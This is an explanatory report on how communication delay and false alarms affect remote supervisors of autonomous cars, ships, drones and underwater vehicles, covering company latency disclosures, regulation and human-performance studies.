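# How communication delay and false alarms affect the remote supervisors of autonomous vehicles, and how risk models count them

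## What does a remote supervisor do, and where do delay and false alarms come in?

A remote supervisor watches over an autonomous vehicle from a distance and steps in when needed. The vehicle may be a robotaxi, a cargo ship, a drone or an underwater survey craft. Its software steers and plans in the conditions engineers built it for, and a person stays on call because those conditions never cover everything a vehicle meets. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) treats remote staff as a way to get a driverless car past the limits of its software. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a non-mandatory code for autonomous ships in May 2026. Fully crewless ships are still few, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, though successful trials are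 multiplying.

A remote supervisor knows about the vehicle only through its messages, and can act only by sending messages back. Messages can arrive late or be wrong, and either fault can lead a competent person to a bad decision. Risk analysts try to express both faults as probabilities of an accident or a failed mission.

### Driving, assisting and monitoring

Remote driving means steering, braking and accelerating a vehicle from a distance, moment by moment. Remote assistance means giving the vehicle information or advice that its own software then carries out or rejects. This distinction comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering body SAE International, and depends on what the person does rather than on whether they use a steering wheel or a mouse.

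Shi and colleagues argue that whether a remote operator is driving or assisting depends on where her input enters the driving software, not on the equipment she uses. The software senses the surroundings, plans a path, and then acts on the steering and brakes. An operator whose input enters at the sensing or planning stage is assisting, while one whose input goes straight to the controllers or actuators is driving. For example, suppose a car has stopped because its software classed a shadow as an obstacle. The operator might turn a wheel and press a pedal to show that she would drive over it. If the software treats those movements only as the answer "no obstacle" and then drives on by itself, she is assisting, even though she used a steering wheel.

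The test also separates the work by how much delay affects it. A remote driver bases every correction on a picture delayed by the link, and the command is delayed again on its way back to the vehicle. An assistant may also be looking at an old picture, but the vehicle's software compares the advice with what the sensors detect at that moment.

American practice became clearer in early 2026, when seven developers answered questions from Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Aurora's remote specialists can advise its driverless trucks but not drive them. For example, a specialist can give advice about an unusual road closure, and the truck follows it only if it finds a safe way to do so (Interiano, 2026). Waymo's remote agents also assist its robotaxis without driving them. Each agent deals with one request, typically within seconds, and then returns to a common pool (McNamara, 2026).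 Tesla permits remote driving as a last resort. Its operators may take direct control once every other intervention has failed and the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the software then limits the car to 10 miles per hour (Steakley, 2026).

It is not always clear whether a tool counts as remote driving. Waymo has one that would let a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, from a lane on a fast road onto the shoulder. McNamara denies that the company has ever used remote driving and says nobody has used this tool outside training. Under Shi and colleagues' test, the classification would depend on whether the prompt goes to the car's planner or its controllers.

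The developers base much of their safety case on the software's ability to refuse a remote supervisor's advice. Nalevanko (2026), in Zoox's letter, argues that even advice based on outdated images is harmless, because the robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. Shi and colleagues see an exception when an assistant tells the car that an area is drivable although the software has detected an object there. The software may then disregard the object. In that case, the car is operating outside the conditions it was designed for and cannot reliably avoid a collision, so a person has to watch it continuously. This exception is significant because requests for help tend to come from places where the car's perception has become uncertain.

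In monitoring with takeover, a person watches one or several vehicles and takes control when something goes wrong. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) describes the monitoring as a one-way stream of information from vehicle to operator, and *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes it as allowing only very limited intervention. Shi and colleagues do not count monitoring as a separate kind of work, arguing that nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look for and react to.

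A similar arrangement exists at sea. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes a system from the research project SEAMLESS in which a crew ashore sees only the most critical information from several vessels. When a ship runs into difficulty, the crew receives an alert and the screens switch to the full view that operators already have of Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre uncrewed survey vessel. People operate that vessel from shore, which is the nearest thing at sea to remote driving. If several ships need help at once, a second crew takes responsibility. Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, reports much the same from coastal surveillance in the Middle East, where operators in one control centre oversee several vessels and intervene when required. Assistance also has a maritime counterpart. Under the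 IMO code (text in IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111th Session*), navigation software may draw up a voyage plan but should not be able to use it until the master, who may be ashore, has approved it.

Supervisors can do little of this underwater. Water impedes radio signals, and acoustic links carry little data, so direct control is difficult, as Thieme and Utne (2017) point out in *A risk model for autonomous marine systems and operation*. Pilots can drive some underwater vehicles through a cable, but the operators of an untethered vehicle prepare the mission, monitor it as well as the link allows, and may change the plan or abort. Sending a new plan is close to assistance, and aborting is a minimal form of takeover. Thieme and Utne based their case study on a REMUS 100, a survey vehicle that a laboratory at their university in Trondheim operates.

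### One message round the loop

Suppose a branch lies across the road in front of a robotaxi. A camera records it, onboard software compresses the image, and a mobile network carries the data to the control centre, where a computer decodes and displays it. The operator sees the branch, works out what it means, chooses a response and enters it with a mouse, button or wheel. Software encodes that input, the network carries it back, and the vehicle decodes it and moves. Every step takes time, and two engineers who quote a "latency" may be counting different steps.

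Transmission delay is the time a message takes to travel from vehicle to operator or back. The network accounts for only part of the lag an operator experiences, so *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) measures from the camera to the display. This "glass-to-glass" latency includes delays from the camera's frame rate and video coding. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) also measure "motion-to-motion" latency in the other direction, from when the operator turns the steering wheel to when the wheel in the car turns. They fixed gyroscopes to both wheels and a light sensor to the operator's screen, and found that the network contributed only about 25 of the roughly 500 milliseconds of delay in their parked test car.

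A round-trip delay is the sum of two one-way delays, one for the video sent to the supervisor and one for the commands sent back to the vehicle. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) treats the two separately. They can differ because video contains far more data than steering commands, so half of a round-trip delay is only a rough estimate of either one.

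Delay also varies from message to message as the network load changes and the vehicle moves, and some messages never arrive. The effect of a lost message on the operator depends on the protocol. Provost and colleagues sent steering commands over TCP, which resends lost data, so losses appear as extra delay. They sent video over UDP, which does not resend, so losses appear as gaps or frozen patches in the picture. If the link fails altogether, the vehicle usually brings itself to a safe stop, called a minimal risk condition. Aurora's trucks also perform a safe manoeuvre of this sort when the link works but no specialist answers. The safety of a stop depends on where it happens, and Waymo's tool for moving a car out of a fast lane implies that vehicles sometimes stop in bad places.

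None of these measurements includes the person. Human reaction time begins when the information is on the screen in front of an operator and ends when the operator has entered a response. Before that there may be a wait, because the only qualified operator is busy with another vehicle. McNamara draws the line expressly: latency is transmission alone, as distinct from the time it takes to assign a request, review it and answer it. At Waymo transmission takes a fraction of a second and the whole exchange takes seconds. Put together, the response to a hazard takes

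delay to the operator + wait for a free operator + reaction time + delay back to the vehicle + the vehicle's own response,

and, for a supervisor who depends on alerts, also the time before the vehicle raises one. The sum has to stay below the available time, which is the time between the appearance of the hazard and the last moment at which the operator can still prevent harm.

An example with invented figures shows why it matters to keep the terms separate. Suppose the delay is 0.2 seconds from the car to the operator and 0.3 seconds back, ignoring the vehicle's own response time. If a remote driver is already watching and reacts in 1 second, the command reaches the car after 1.5 seconds, a third of which is transmission. If a remote assistant first spends 3 seconds finishing another case and then 4 seconds understanding the scene, the answer arrives after 7.5 seconds, and transmission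 is only a fifteenth of that. A link twice as fast would save each of them 0.25 seconds, which the driver would notice, but the assistant would gain far more from a colleague who could share the cases. The proportions are different again for underwater vehicles, since Thieme and Utne class any delay under 20 seconds as short.

How long a request waits depends largely on staffing. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or more than 40 cars per agent, and only agents with the right certificate can take a given request. Tesla's operators work from a queue. Zoox monitors its staff's workload and, if necessary, offers fewer robotaxis or moves sessions to another centre. Waymo's agents do not watch any car between requests, so they start each case without having seen what led up to it. This presumably lengthens their reaction time even when there is no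 wait.

### False alarms, misses and erroneous messages

A false alarm is an alert or request for help when nothing needs the operator's attention. A miss occurs when something does need attention but no alert comes.

Erroneous status messages overlap with both false alarms and misses. A status message reports the vehicle's condition, position, surroundings or intentions, and it is erroneous if the report is untrue. An underwater vehicle may report a position that is 200 metres off without raising any alarm. If a vehicle with a failing thruster reports that all systems are normal, the erroneous message accompanies a miss. But a request for help can be needless without containing anything untrue. McNamara writes that Waymo's software sends requests even when it could confidently proceed, and resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. Whether those requests were false alarms may depend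 on when they are judged, since more context might have helped when the car sent the request, but often nothing needs attention by the time an agent opens it.

Worse, analysts use "false alarm rate" for three different quantities. Suppose that a vehicle checks its condition 1,000 times in a day, and that something is really wrong on 10 of those occasions:

| | Something wrong | Nothing wrong | Total |
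|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| No alarm | 1 | 954 | 955 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

In signal detection theory, which describes how people and instruments tell signals from noise, the false alarm rate is the share of quiet occasions that produce an alarm. Here that is 36 of 990, or 3.6 per cent. Studies of alarms in real workplaces often give the share of alarms that are false, because nobody there counts the quiet occasions. Here that is 36 of 45, or 80 per cent. Thieme and Utne use the term for the share of all status messages that contain wrong information. If the vehicle sent 10,000 status messages that day and 50 were erroneous (the 36 false alarms, the false all-clear behind the one miss, and 13 other wrong readings that set off no alarm), their rate would be 0.5 per cent. "Erroneous message rate" is a better name for this measure, and "false alarm rate" without qualification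 is best kept for the share of quiet occasions that produce an alarm.

The same vehicle on the same day thus has a false alarm rate of 3.6, 80 or 0.5 per cent, depending on the denominator, and each figure is correct. Comparing rates with different denominators is meaningless, and converting one into another requires counts that publications seldom give. The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how often real problems occur. On a calmer day, with one real problem instead of ten, the same equipment would still raise an alarm on 3.6 per cent of quiet occasions, but about 36 of its 37 alarms, or 97 per cent, would be false. If the vehicle sent another 10,000 routine messages, all of them correct, the erroneous message rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent, while the operator heard exactly the same alarms. Thieme and Utne call the erroneous message rate high when more than one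 message in 1,000 is wrong, but that threshold can't be applied directly to an experiment in which, say, a fifth of the alarms are false.

### How both reach a decision

A late or wrong message causes harm through what the operator does, or fails to do, in response. Researchers usually explain this using three concepts, including situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. The IMO code defines it in almost the same steps. An operator with a delayed picture sees the past, so she has to estimate what is happening now before she can predict what comes next. If a message is wrong, she may reason correctly but from false information.

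Thieme and Utne adopt a definition of trust as the willingness to believe or use a system's information. More trust is not always better, and they treat both distrust and overreliance as harmful in their network. False alarms affect trust most directly, and through trust they affect compliance (acting when the system raises an alarm) and reliance (attending to other things while the system is silent).

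Workload is the demand that tasks place on the operator. A false alarm adds a task, and a slow link keeps each task open longer. An operator with too many open tasks reacts more slowly to the next one, and the other vehicles in the queue wait longer for an answer.

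## How long are the delays in practice, and does any rule limit them?

The fullest public delay figures for road vehicles come from an inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey, whose office published the companies' answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* at the end of March 2026. Waymo's figures and May Mobility's usual range appear in the companies' letters. The rest come from private correspondence with the senator's staff, so outsiders can't check how the companies defined them.

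| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case | Distance covered at 50 km/h in the usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms | 1.4 to 1.9 m |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | none given | 2.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | none given | 2.8 m |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | none given | 3.5 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | none given | 4.2 m and 1.1 m |
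| Zoox | none published | 333 ms | |
| Aurora, Tesla | none given | none given | |

Markey's staff do not specify whether the two worst cases are one-way or round-trip. Motional's two figures are the most informative because they give the delay in each direction separately. The round trip is 380 milliseconds, but half of that, 190 milliseconds, is far too low an estimate of the delay in what the operator sees and more than twice the actual delay in what she sends.

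Markey had instead asked about two intervals, the first from when a vehicle generates a request until a person begins to deal with it, and the second from that person's input until the vehicle acts. The first interval includes any wait for a free operator. None of the published letters gives a number for either interval. The closest is McNamara's rough figure of seconds for the whole exchange at Waymo.

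### What a median leaves out

McNamara's figures of 150 and 250 milliseconds are medians, although Markey's staff discuss them as averages. A median of 150 milliseconds means that half of the messages took at least that long, and some could have taken much longer.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 messages take 150 milliseconds and the other ten take 3 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 42 metres. The median is 150 milliseconds and the mean is about 179, so neither reveals the long delays. A high percentile, such as the delay that only one message in 200 exceeds, would reveal them. Late messages also tend to cluster, because a crowded mobile cell or poor coverage slows everything a car sends from that area, so all ten might come from one car at one junction.

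May Mobility's worst-case figure of 500 milliseconds might be the longest delay the company ever recorded, or it might be the age at which the software discards a message. In May Mobility's letter, DuPuis (2026) writes that the system prevents the execution of expired commands, so some cut-off exists. If that cut-off is 500 milliseconds, the recorded delay of the commands the vehicle carries out can never exceed 500 milliseconds, however bad the network is.

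The figures may also leave out part of the lag, because McNamara's definition of latency doesn't specify whether Waymo counts the camera, the video coding and the display. Small messages can travel faster than the median. For example, Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach operators in about 100 milliseconds.

McNamara argues that physical distance matters much less than network distance, since Waymo's American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's staff reply that latency for the Philippines is two-thirds higher. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so 1,000 miles of cable adds only 8 milliseconds, too little to show in figures rounded to the nearest 50. McNamara's comparison within the United States therefore shows little about an ocean crossing. The Philippines are some 11,000 to 12,000 kilometres from the American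 west coast, and a straight cable of that length would add nearly 60 milliseconds. Distance therefore explains over half of the 100-millisecond gap, and real cables are longer than the straight line.

### Ships, drones and underwater vehicles

A ship beyond the reach of coastal mobile networks depends on satellites, and its delay depends mostly on their altitude. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at about 35,800 kilometres. A signal travels at least 71,600 kilometres up to it and back down, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. A message and its reply therefore take at least 0.48 seconds, and usually 0.6 seconds or more because equipment and ground networks add delay. Satellites in low orbit, such as Starlink's, fly at around 500 kilometres, so the trip up and down takes only 3 or 4 milliseconds. Round trips through them typically take a few tens of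 milliseconds in total, but longer in mid-ocean if the signal has to pass between satellites to reach a ground station.

Drones use either kind of link, or a direct radio link when the pilot is near enough. Military pilots who fly large drones through geostationary satellites have worked with a lag of one to two seconds between a command and its visible effect, much longer than the distance to the satellite alone would cause. Traditionally, a second crew at the airfield handled take-off and landing over a direct radio link, and the satellite link was used for the cruise, when the lag matters less.

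Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so each kilometre between an underwater vehicle and its operator adds 0.67 seconds one-way. Distance alone delays a message by ten seconds only at a range of 15 kilometres, and many survey missions stay much closer than that. Most of the remaining delay comes from the channel's limited capacity. A slow acoustic modem may carry 80 bits a second, so a 32-byte message takes 3.2 seconds to send. Vehicles that share the water have to take turns, and messages corrupted by noise or echoes have to be sent again. With two repeats and a short wait for its turn, a message from 2 kilometres away can easily arrive more than ten seconds late.

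The interval between messages also adds to the delay. If an underwater vehicle reports its position every 60 seconds, the latest report on the operator's screen would be 30 seconds old on average even if transmission were instant. A vehicle outside acoustic range cannot report to its operators until it surfaces, which may be hours later. Thieme and Utne call any delay under 20 seconds short, which is reasonable for underwater vehicles, though it would be absurd for a car.

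### Distance travelled during the delay

Multiplying a vehicle's speed by the delay gives the distance it travels before its message reaches the operator, so all these links can be compared by distance. The speeds and delays below are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Vehicle and link | One-way delay | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship, geostationary satellite | 0.3 s | 12 knots | 2 m |
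| Robotaxi, mobile network | 0.3 s | 50 km/h | 4 m |
| Truck on a motorway, mobile network | 0.3 s | 100 km/h | 8 m |
| Large drone, geostationary satellite | 0.3 s | 300 km/h | 25 m |
| Underwater vehicle, acoustic link | 40 s | 1.5 m/s | 60 m |

Two metres is a small fraction of a cargo ship's length, and the ship needs far more than that to stop or turn. Four metres is about the length of a small car, or the width of a pedestrian crossing. The underwater vehicle has the largest error even though it is by far the slowest in the table, because its delay is more than a hundred times longer.

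Wempe (2026) writes in Motional's letter that the company's remote assistance typically takes place while the car is stationary or moving very slowly. The car then travels almost no distance during the delay, but the traffic around it keeps moving. If the car is waiting to pull out, an oncoming vehicle at 50 km/h is about 4 metres closer than it appears in a picture 0.3 seconds old.

Whether a delay is dangerous depends on how quickly the hazard develops, as well as on distance. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, there are about 1.1 seconds before impact, even before allowing for the distance the car needs to brake. A round-trip delay of 0.6 seconds uses more than half of that time, and no person can perceive, decide and act in what remains. Two ships 5 kilometres apart, approaching each other at a combined 24 knots, have almost seven minutes before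 they meet, and the same delay uses about 0.15% of that time.

How much a delay matters depends on the share of the available time it takes up. If an underwater vehicle moving at 1.5 metres a second is 30 metres from a rock face, it will reach the rock in 20 seconds. A warning that takes 40 seconds to reach the operator would arrive too late, so the vehicle has to avoid the rock by itself. But if the same vehicle's battery is draining too fast and will be empty in two hours, a 40-second delay hardly affects the decision to abort.

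### Do the companies' delays endanger anyone?

Markey's staff think these delays may be dangerous. They argue that dangerous situations can arise within tenths of a second, that late information could lead an assistant to give bad guidance, and that each company has in effect set its own safety threshold. They cite research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made remote driving dangerous. They also acknowledge that no research has identified the delay at which remote *assistance* becomes dangerous, and that more delay may be acceptable when a person is on board to supervise, as is usual at Motional.

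The companies answer that the vehicle remains responsible for driving. According to McNamara, requests to Waymo's agents are not meant to help with real-time collision avoidance, and a car that detects a collision is designed to pull over whether or not an agent confirms the collision. Markey requested latency figures, but Interiano instead points to the safe manoeuvre that Aurora's trucks perform when no specialist answers. Nalevanko makes a similar case for Zoox.

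The companies have the stronger argument about emergencies. If a situation turned dangerous within tenths of a second, an assistant could not help even over a link with no delay, because human reaction time alone is longer than that. Only the onboard software could respond. The difference in delay between Waymo's centres also matters little for ordinary requests. If the extra 100 milliseconds applies in both directions, moving an agent from Arizona to the Philippines adds 0.2 seconds to an exchange that lasts several seconds.

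The companies' case is weaker where it depends on the vehicle managing without help. Markey's staff point out that a car that stops when the connection fails needs that connection to continue its trip, and that the companies assume it can reach a safe place unaided. The companies also ask the public to trust that the software will reject outdated advice, but a Waymo car's illegal pass of a school bus has put that in some doubt. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles request assistance, so outsiders cannot estimate how many decisions depend on the connection.

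Some of these companies must already have a numerical limit on acceptable delay. A Waymo car looks for a place to pull over if it cannot maintain a stable connection, May Mobility's commands expire, and Steakley writes that Tesla's cars check the quality of the connection before accepting direct control. Software needs a criterion to make such checks. Markey's staff are therefore literally right that companies set their own thresholds. Those thresholds would be more useful to a regulator than a median delay, because they determine how old a picture or command can be before the vehicle stops using it.

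### What the law requires

American federal law sets no limit. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey pointed out in the original letters that manufacturers face no latency standard for the data they send to remote assistants, and the inquiry found none. When the office released the findings, it said Markey was working on legislation to put "strict guardrails" on the use of remote operators. He does not appear to have introduced such a bill by early December 2026. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), the Department of Transportation's national strategy for automated vehicles, released in September, creates no binding obligations. The strategy does include plans for an early step towards performance standards for automated driving, and those standards might one day cover the remote link.

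California's draft rules, which the state's motor vehicle department published in January (California DMV, 2026), require manufacturers to disclose latency but do not limit it. Before testing or deploying cars without a driver, a manufacturer must describe its safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The description must include the average and maximum latencies between the vehicle and the remote assistant. The manufacturer must also describe the tests it performed to ensure that operations are robust at those latencies. The department announced on 28 April that it had adopted the new rules, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

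This question has one advantage over a flat limit, which is that the department can judge each company's argument on its merits. A company whose cars request help only when stationary can justify a longer delay than one whose cars request it while moving. Manufacturers must also state their maximum delay, which most of the companies did not give Markey. But the answers may never become public. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV notes that trade-secret exemptions protect what manufacturers submit. The DMV also dropped a proposal that manufacturers report every material change to the safety case within ten business days. A manufacturer now describes its safety case when it applies or when the department asks. If a company later moved its assistants to a centre with a longer delay, it could apparently leave the old figures on file until its next application or the department's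 next request.

California requires a permit for remote drivers but not for remote assistants. The department had proposed permits for assistants too but dropped the idea, reasoning that they do not perform the driving task. Governor Newsom signed a newer state law, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026. From July 2028 it will require remote drivers to be based in the United States and hold an American licence, according to the bill summary in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese. If the law uses the department's definitions, Waymo's agents in the Philippines fall outside this rule because they only assist. A rule about location is a poor substitute for one about delay because it removes only the ocean crossing, and an overloaded mobile cell in San Francisco can add far more than 60 milliseconds.

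German law relies on approval in advance. Since 2021 the Road Traffic Act has required autonomous vehicles to keep a "sufficiently stable" radio link to their technical supervisor, the German counterpart of a remote assistant, and to bring themselves to a minimal risk condition if the link breaks. The phrase sets no numerical limit on delay. A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025, for a trial period of five years and only in areas that the authorities have approved. Approval lets officials refuse a link they consider too slow for the streets in question, whether or not they apply the same limit to every applicant.

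Britain has no statutory maximum delay either. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows licensed operators to take responsibility for vehicles that travel without anyone in charge on board, but leaves most technical requirements to later regulations. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised that companies should need special permission to remotely drive an unoccupied car from beyond line of sight. It also advised the government to prohibit remote driving from abroad, partly because British police can do little about a driver in another country.

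At sea, the IMO code can't impose a delay limit while it remains non-mandatory. A country could set a maximum delay in its conditions for ships under its flag, but a sensible limit would depend on the task. The satellite lag that takes up less than one per cent of an approaching ship's available time in open water could matter a good deal to someone steering the same ship alongside a quay.

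## How does delay spoil remote driving?

A driver keeps a car in its lane by making small corrections and watching what each one does. If the car drifts left, she turns the wheel slightly to the right, sees the car come back and straightens up. When she drives remotely over a slow link, the screen shows no response for a moment after she turns the wheel, so her natural reaction is to turn it further. By the time she sees the first correction working, the car has already received the second and is heading for the other side of the lane.

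A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this turns into weaving. Suppose the car is 1 metre left of the centre of its lane, and every half-second the driver shifts it back by all or half of its distance from the centre as shown on her screen. The table gives the car's true position after each correction, in metres, with positive numbers to the left.

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
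|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current picture, full correction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picture half a second old, full correction | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Picture half a second old, half correction | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.13 | 0 |

Because the picture is delayed, the driver still sees the car 1 metre to the left after her first correction has centred it, so she moves it another metre to the right. The car then keeps swinging back and forth. She can stop this by correcting only half the error she sees, but the car then takes about 3 seconds to settle instead of half a second.

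In *Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation* (2022), an operator drove a test vehicle around a corner over a delayed link. On the first lap, the vehicle began its turn about half a metre too late. The operator steered harder to compensate, and the vehicle swung from side to side after the corner. On the second lap, the operator steered more rapidly and stayed closer to the track, but the vehicle still swung slightly.

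### How much stability a delay costs

Control engineers express the effect of a delay as an angle. One complete weave, from left to right and back again, counts as 360 degrees, or 2π radians, and a delay shifts every correction back by

phase lag = frequency × delay.

A driver correcting at 2 radians per second completes a cycle in just over 3 seconds, so a delay of 0.3 seconds adds a lag of 0.6 radians, or about 34 degrees. If the lags around the whole control loop add up to 180 degrees, each correction pushes the car the way it is already swinging. The weaving then grows if the corrections are strong enough. The phase margin is how many more degrees of lag the loop can take before this happens.

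The crossover model, which Duane McRuer and his colleagues developed for aircraft pilots in the 1960s, gives a rough estimate of the margin. In this model, the driver and the vehicle together use up 90 of the 180 degrees, and the driver's reaction delay uses up more. A driver who reacts in 0.3 seconds and corrects at 2 radians per second has a margin of 56 degrees. Adding a round-trip transmission delay of 0.3 seconds reduces the margin to 21 degrees. If the round trip takes 0.6 seconds, the margin falls below zero and the car weaves more and more widely.

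The remote driver can recover the margin by correcting more slowly. At 1 radian per second, the same 0.6-second round trip leaves her a margin of 38 degrees, but she takes twice as long to correct an error. Driving more slowly also helps, because the same turn of the wheel then moves the car sideways more slowly.

The phase lag depends on the total delay around the loop, so in theory a tenth of a second of delay in the video does as much harm as the same delay in the commands. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* offers a check on this, though it tested a software controller rather than people. A lane-keeping program steered a simulated car at a target speed of 30 km/h, using only a delayed camera picture, and attempted 30 runs at each of six delay settings.

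| Video delay, one-way | Command delay, one-way | Total | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 ms | about 9 ms | 71 ms | 30 of 30 |
| 136 ms | about 9 ms | 145 ms | 28 of 30 |
| 211 ms | about 9 ms | 220 ms | 15 of 30 |
| 287 ms | about 9 ms | 296 ms | 11 of 30 |
| 211 ms | 83 ms | 294 ms | 9 of 30 |
| 287 ms | 108 ms | 395 ms | 3 of 30 |

The fourth and fifth settings have almost the same total delay, divided differently between video and commands, and the program completed almost the same number of runs in both. The direction of the delay doesn't seem to matter to people either. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarises a 2006 study of ground robots by Luck and colleagues, in which the direction affected neither the results nor the operators' impressions.

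The paper places the collapse between 150 and 225 milliseconds of one-way video delay, on top of a baseline of about 62 milliseconds. The largest loss came one step earlier, when the added delay rose from 75 to 150 milliseconds. Neither range applies to human drivers. The program used the same steering rules and target speed at every delay, whereas a person would slow down and start turning earlier. A person's reaction time, however, would add to the delay.

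### Moving and waiting

An operator can avoid weaving by waiting to see the result of each correction before making the next. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell described this move-and-wait strategy in 1963, after experiments with a remotely controlled mechanical arm. Their operators made one movement, waited for the delayed feedback, and then made another.

The strategy is stable but slow, because the operator must wait one round trip for every movement. With a 0.6-second round trip, a manoeuvre with five movements takes at least 3 seconds longer than it would without delay. That may be acceptable for a planetary rover or a car edging out of a blocked lane, but a car at 50 km/h travels more than 8 metres during a single wait.

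MacKenzie and Ware (1993), in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, found that lag slows people similarly even when they don't deliberately wait. Eight people used a mouse to move a cursor onto targets of various sizes and distances, with lags between 8 and 225 milliseconds. The average movement took 911 milliseconds at the shortest lag and 1,493 at the longest, and the share of misses rose from 3.6 to 11.3 per cent. An extra 217 milliseconds of lag thus added 582 milliseconds to the average movement.

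To explain this, they started from Fitts's law, which relates the time a movement takes to its difficulty. Difficulty depends on the distance to the target (A) and the target's width (W), and its unit is the bit:

difficulty = log₂(A/W + 1).

One interpretation is that people approach a target in a series of smaller movements, each of which narrows down what remains, and that the difficulty roughly counts them. If so, the person pays for the lag once per small movement, and lag should multiply difficulty. Their fitted formula, in milliseconds, is

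movement time = 230 + (169 + lag) × difficulty.

Take a target three times as far away as it is wide, which has a difficulty of 2 bits. The movement takes 568 milliseconds without lag and 968 with a lag of 200 milliseconds. If the target is fifteen times as far away as it is wide, the difficulty is 4 bits and the time rises from 906 to 1,706 milliseconds. The same lag costs 0.4 seconds on the easy target and 0.8 on the hard one. (In MacKenzie and Ware's own example, with a 7-bit target and a lag of 500 milliseconds, they print an answer of 5.9 seconds, but the formula gives 4.9.)

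A simpler model, in which lag adds a fixed amount of time, fitted the data nearly as well, explaining 90 per cent of the variance against 94. But Ware and Balakrishnan, in *Reaching for objects in VR displays*, found the multiplying effect again when people reached for objects in three dimensions, with lag slowing them most when the targets were small. For a remote driver, a gap between two parked vans is a small target and an empty lane is a large one, so the same link may be adequate for the lane but not for the gap. The formula can't predict collisions, though, because it applies only when people can take as long as they need, which a driver can do only by slowing down.

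### What happened when people drove

The most-cited delay limit for remote driving, 300 milliseconds, comes from a 2019 simulator study reprinted in Neumeier's doctoral thesis, *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios* (2023). Twenty-eight people who had never driven remotely steered a simulated car around gentle bends, through a slalom of pylons and into a parking space. They did each task with 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds of added delay each way, so the added round-trip delays were 0, 300 and 600 milliseconds, on top of about 67 milliseconds in the simulator itself. The medians were as follows.

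| | No added delay | 300 ms round trip | 600 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom, speed | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Slalom, variation in lane position | 1.07 m | 1.27 m | 1.41 m |
| Bends, speed | 38.3 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 31.4 km/h |
| Bends, variation in lane position | 0.96 m | 1.07 m | 1.30 m |
| Workload, sum of six ratings | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13 |

Variation in lane position, measured as the standard deviation of the car's distance from the centre line, was significantly greater only at a delay of 600 milliseconds, after correction for the number of comparisons. In the slalom, people already drove significantly more slowly at 300 milliseconds and turned the wheel further. The delay made no significant difference to any measure in parking, which took place at about 4 km/h.

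The researchers concluded that trained operators might cope with round trips below 300 milliseconds, but they tested no trained operators and no constant round-trip delay between 0 and 300. They also wrote that about 300 milliseconds already made driving worse. Even so, 300 milliseconds soon became an engineering requirement. Neumeier's September 2019 slides, *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, subtract 50 milliseconds for sensors and actuators from a "tolerable" 300 to get a maximum network latency of 250. The study's one-way figures are also easy to mistake for round-trip totals. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues list the levels as 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds without mentioning that each applied in both directions, which makes the harmful delay look half as long as it was.

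In *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had twenty people drive a simulated double lane change between cones, five times at each of seven delays from 0 to 900 milliseconds. They added the whole delay between the driver's controls and the simulated car, so each figure is the total for the control loop. Path error hardly changed up to 300 milliseconds. At 400 milliseconds it was 19 per cent higher than with no delay, at 500 it was 59 per cent higher, and at 900 it was more than three and a half times as high.

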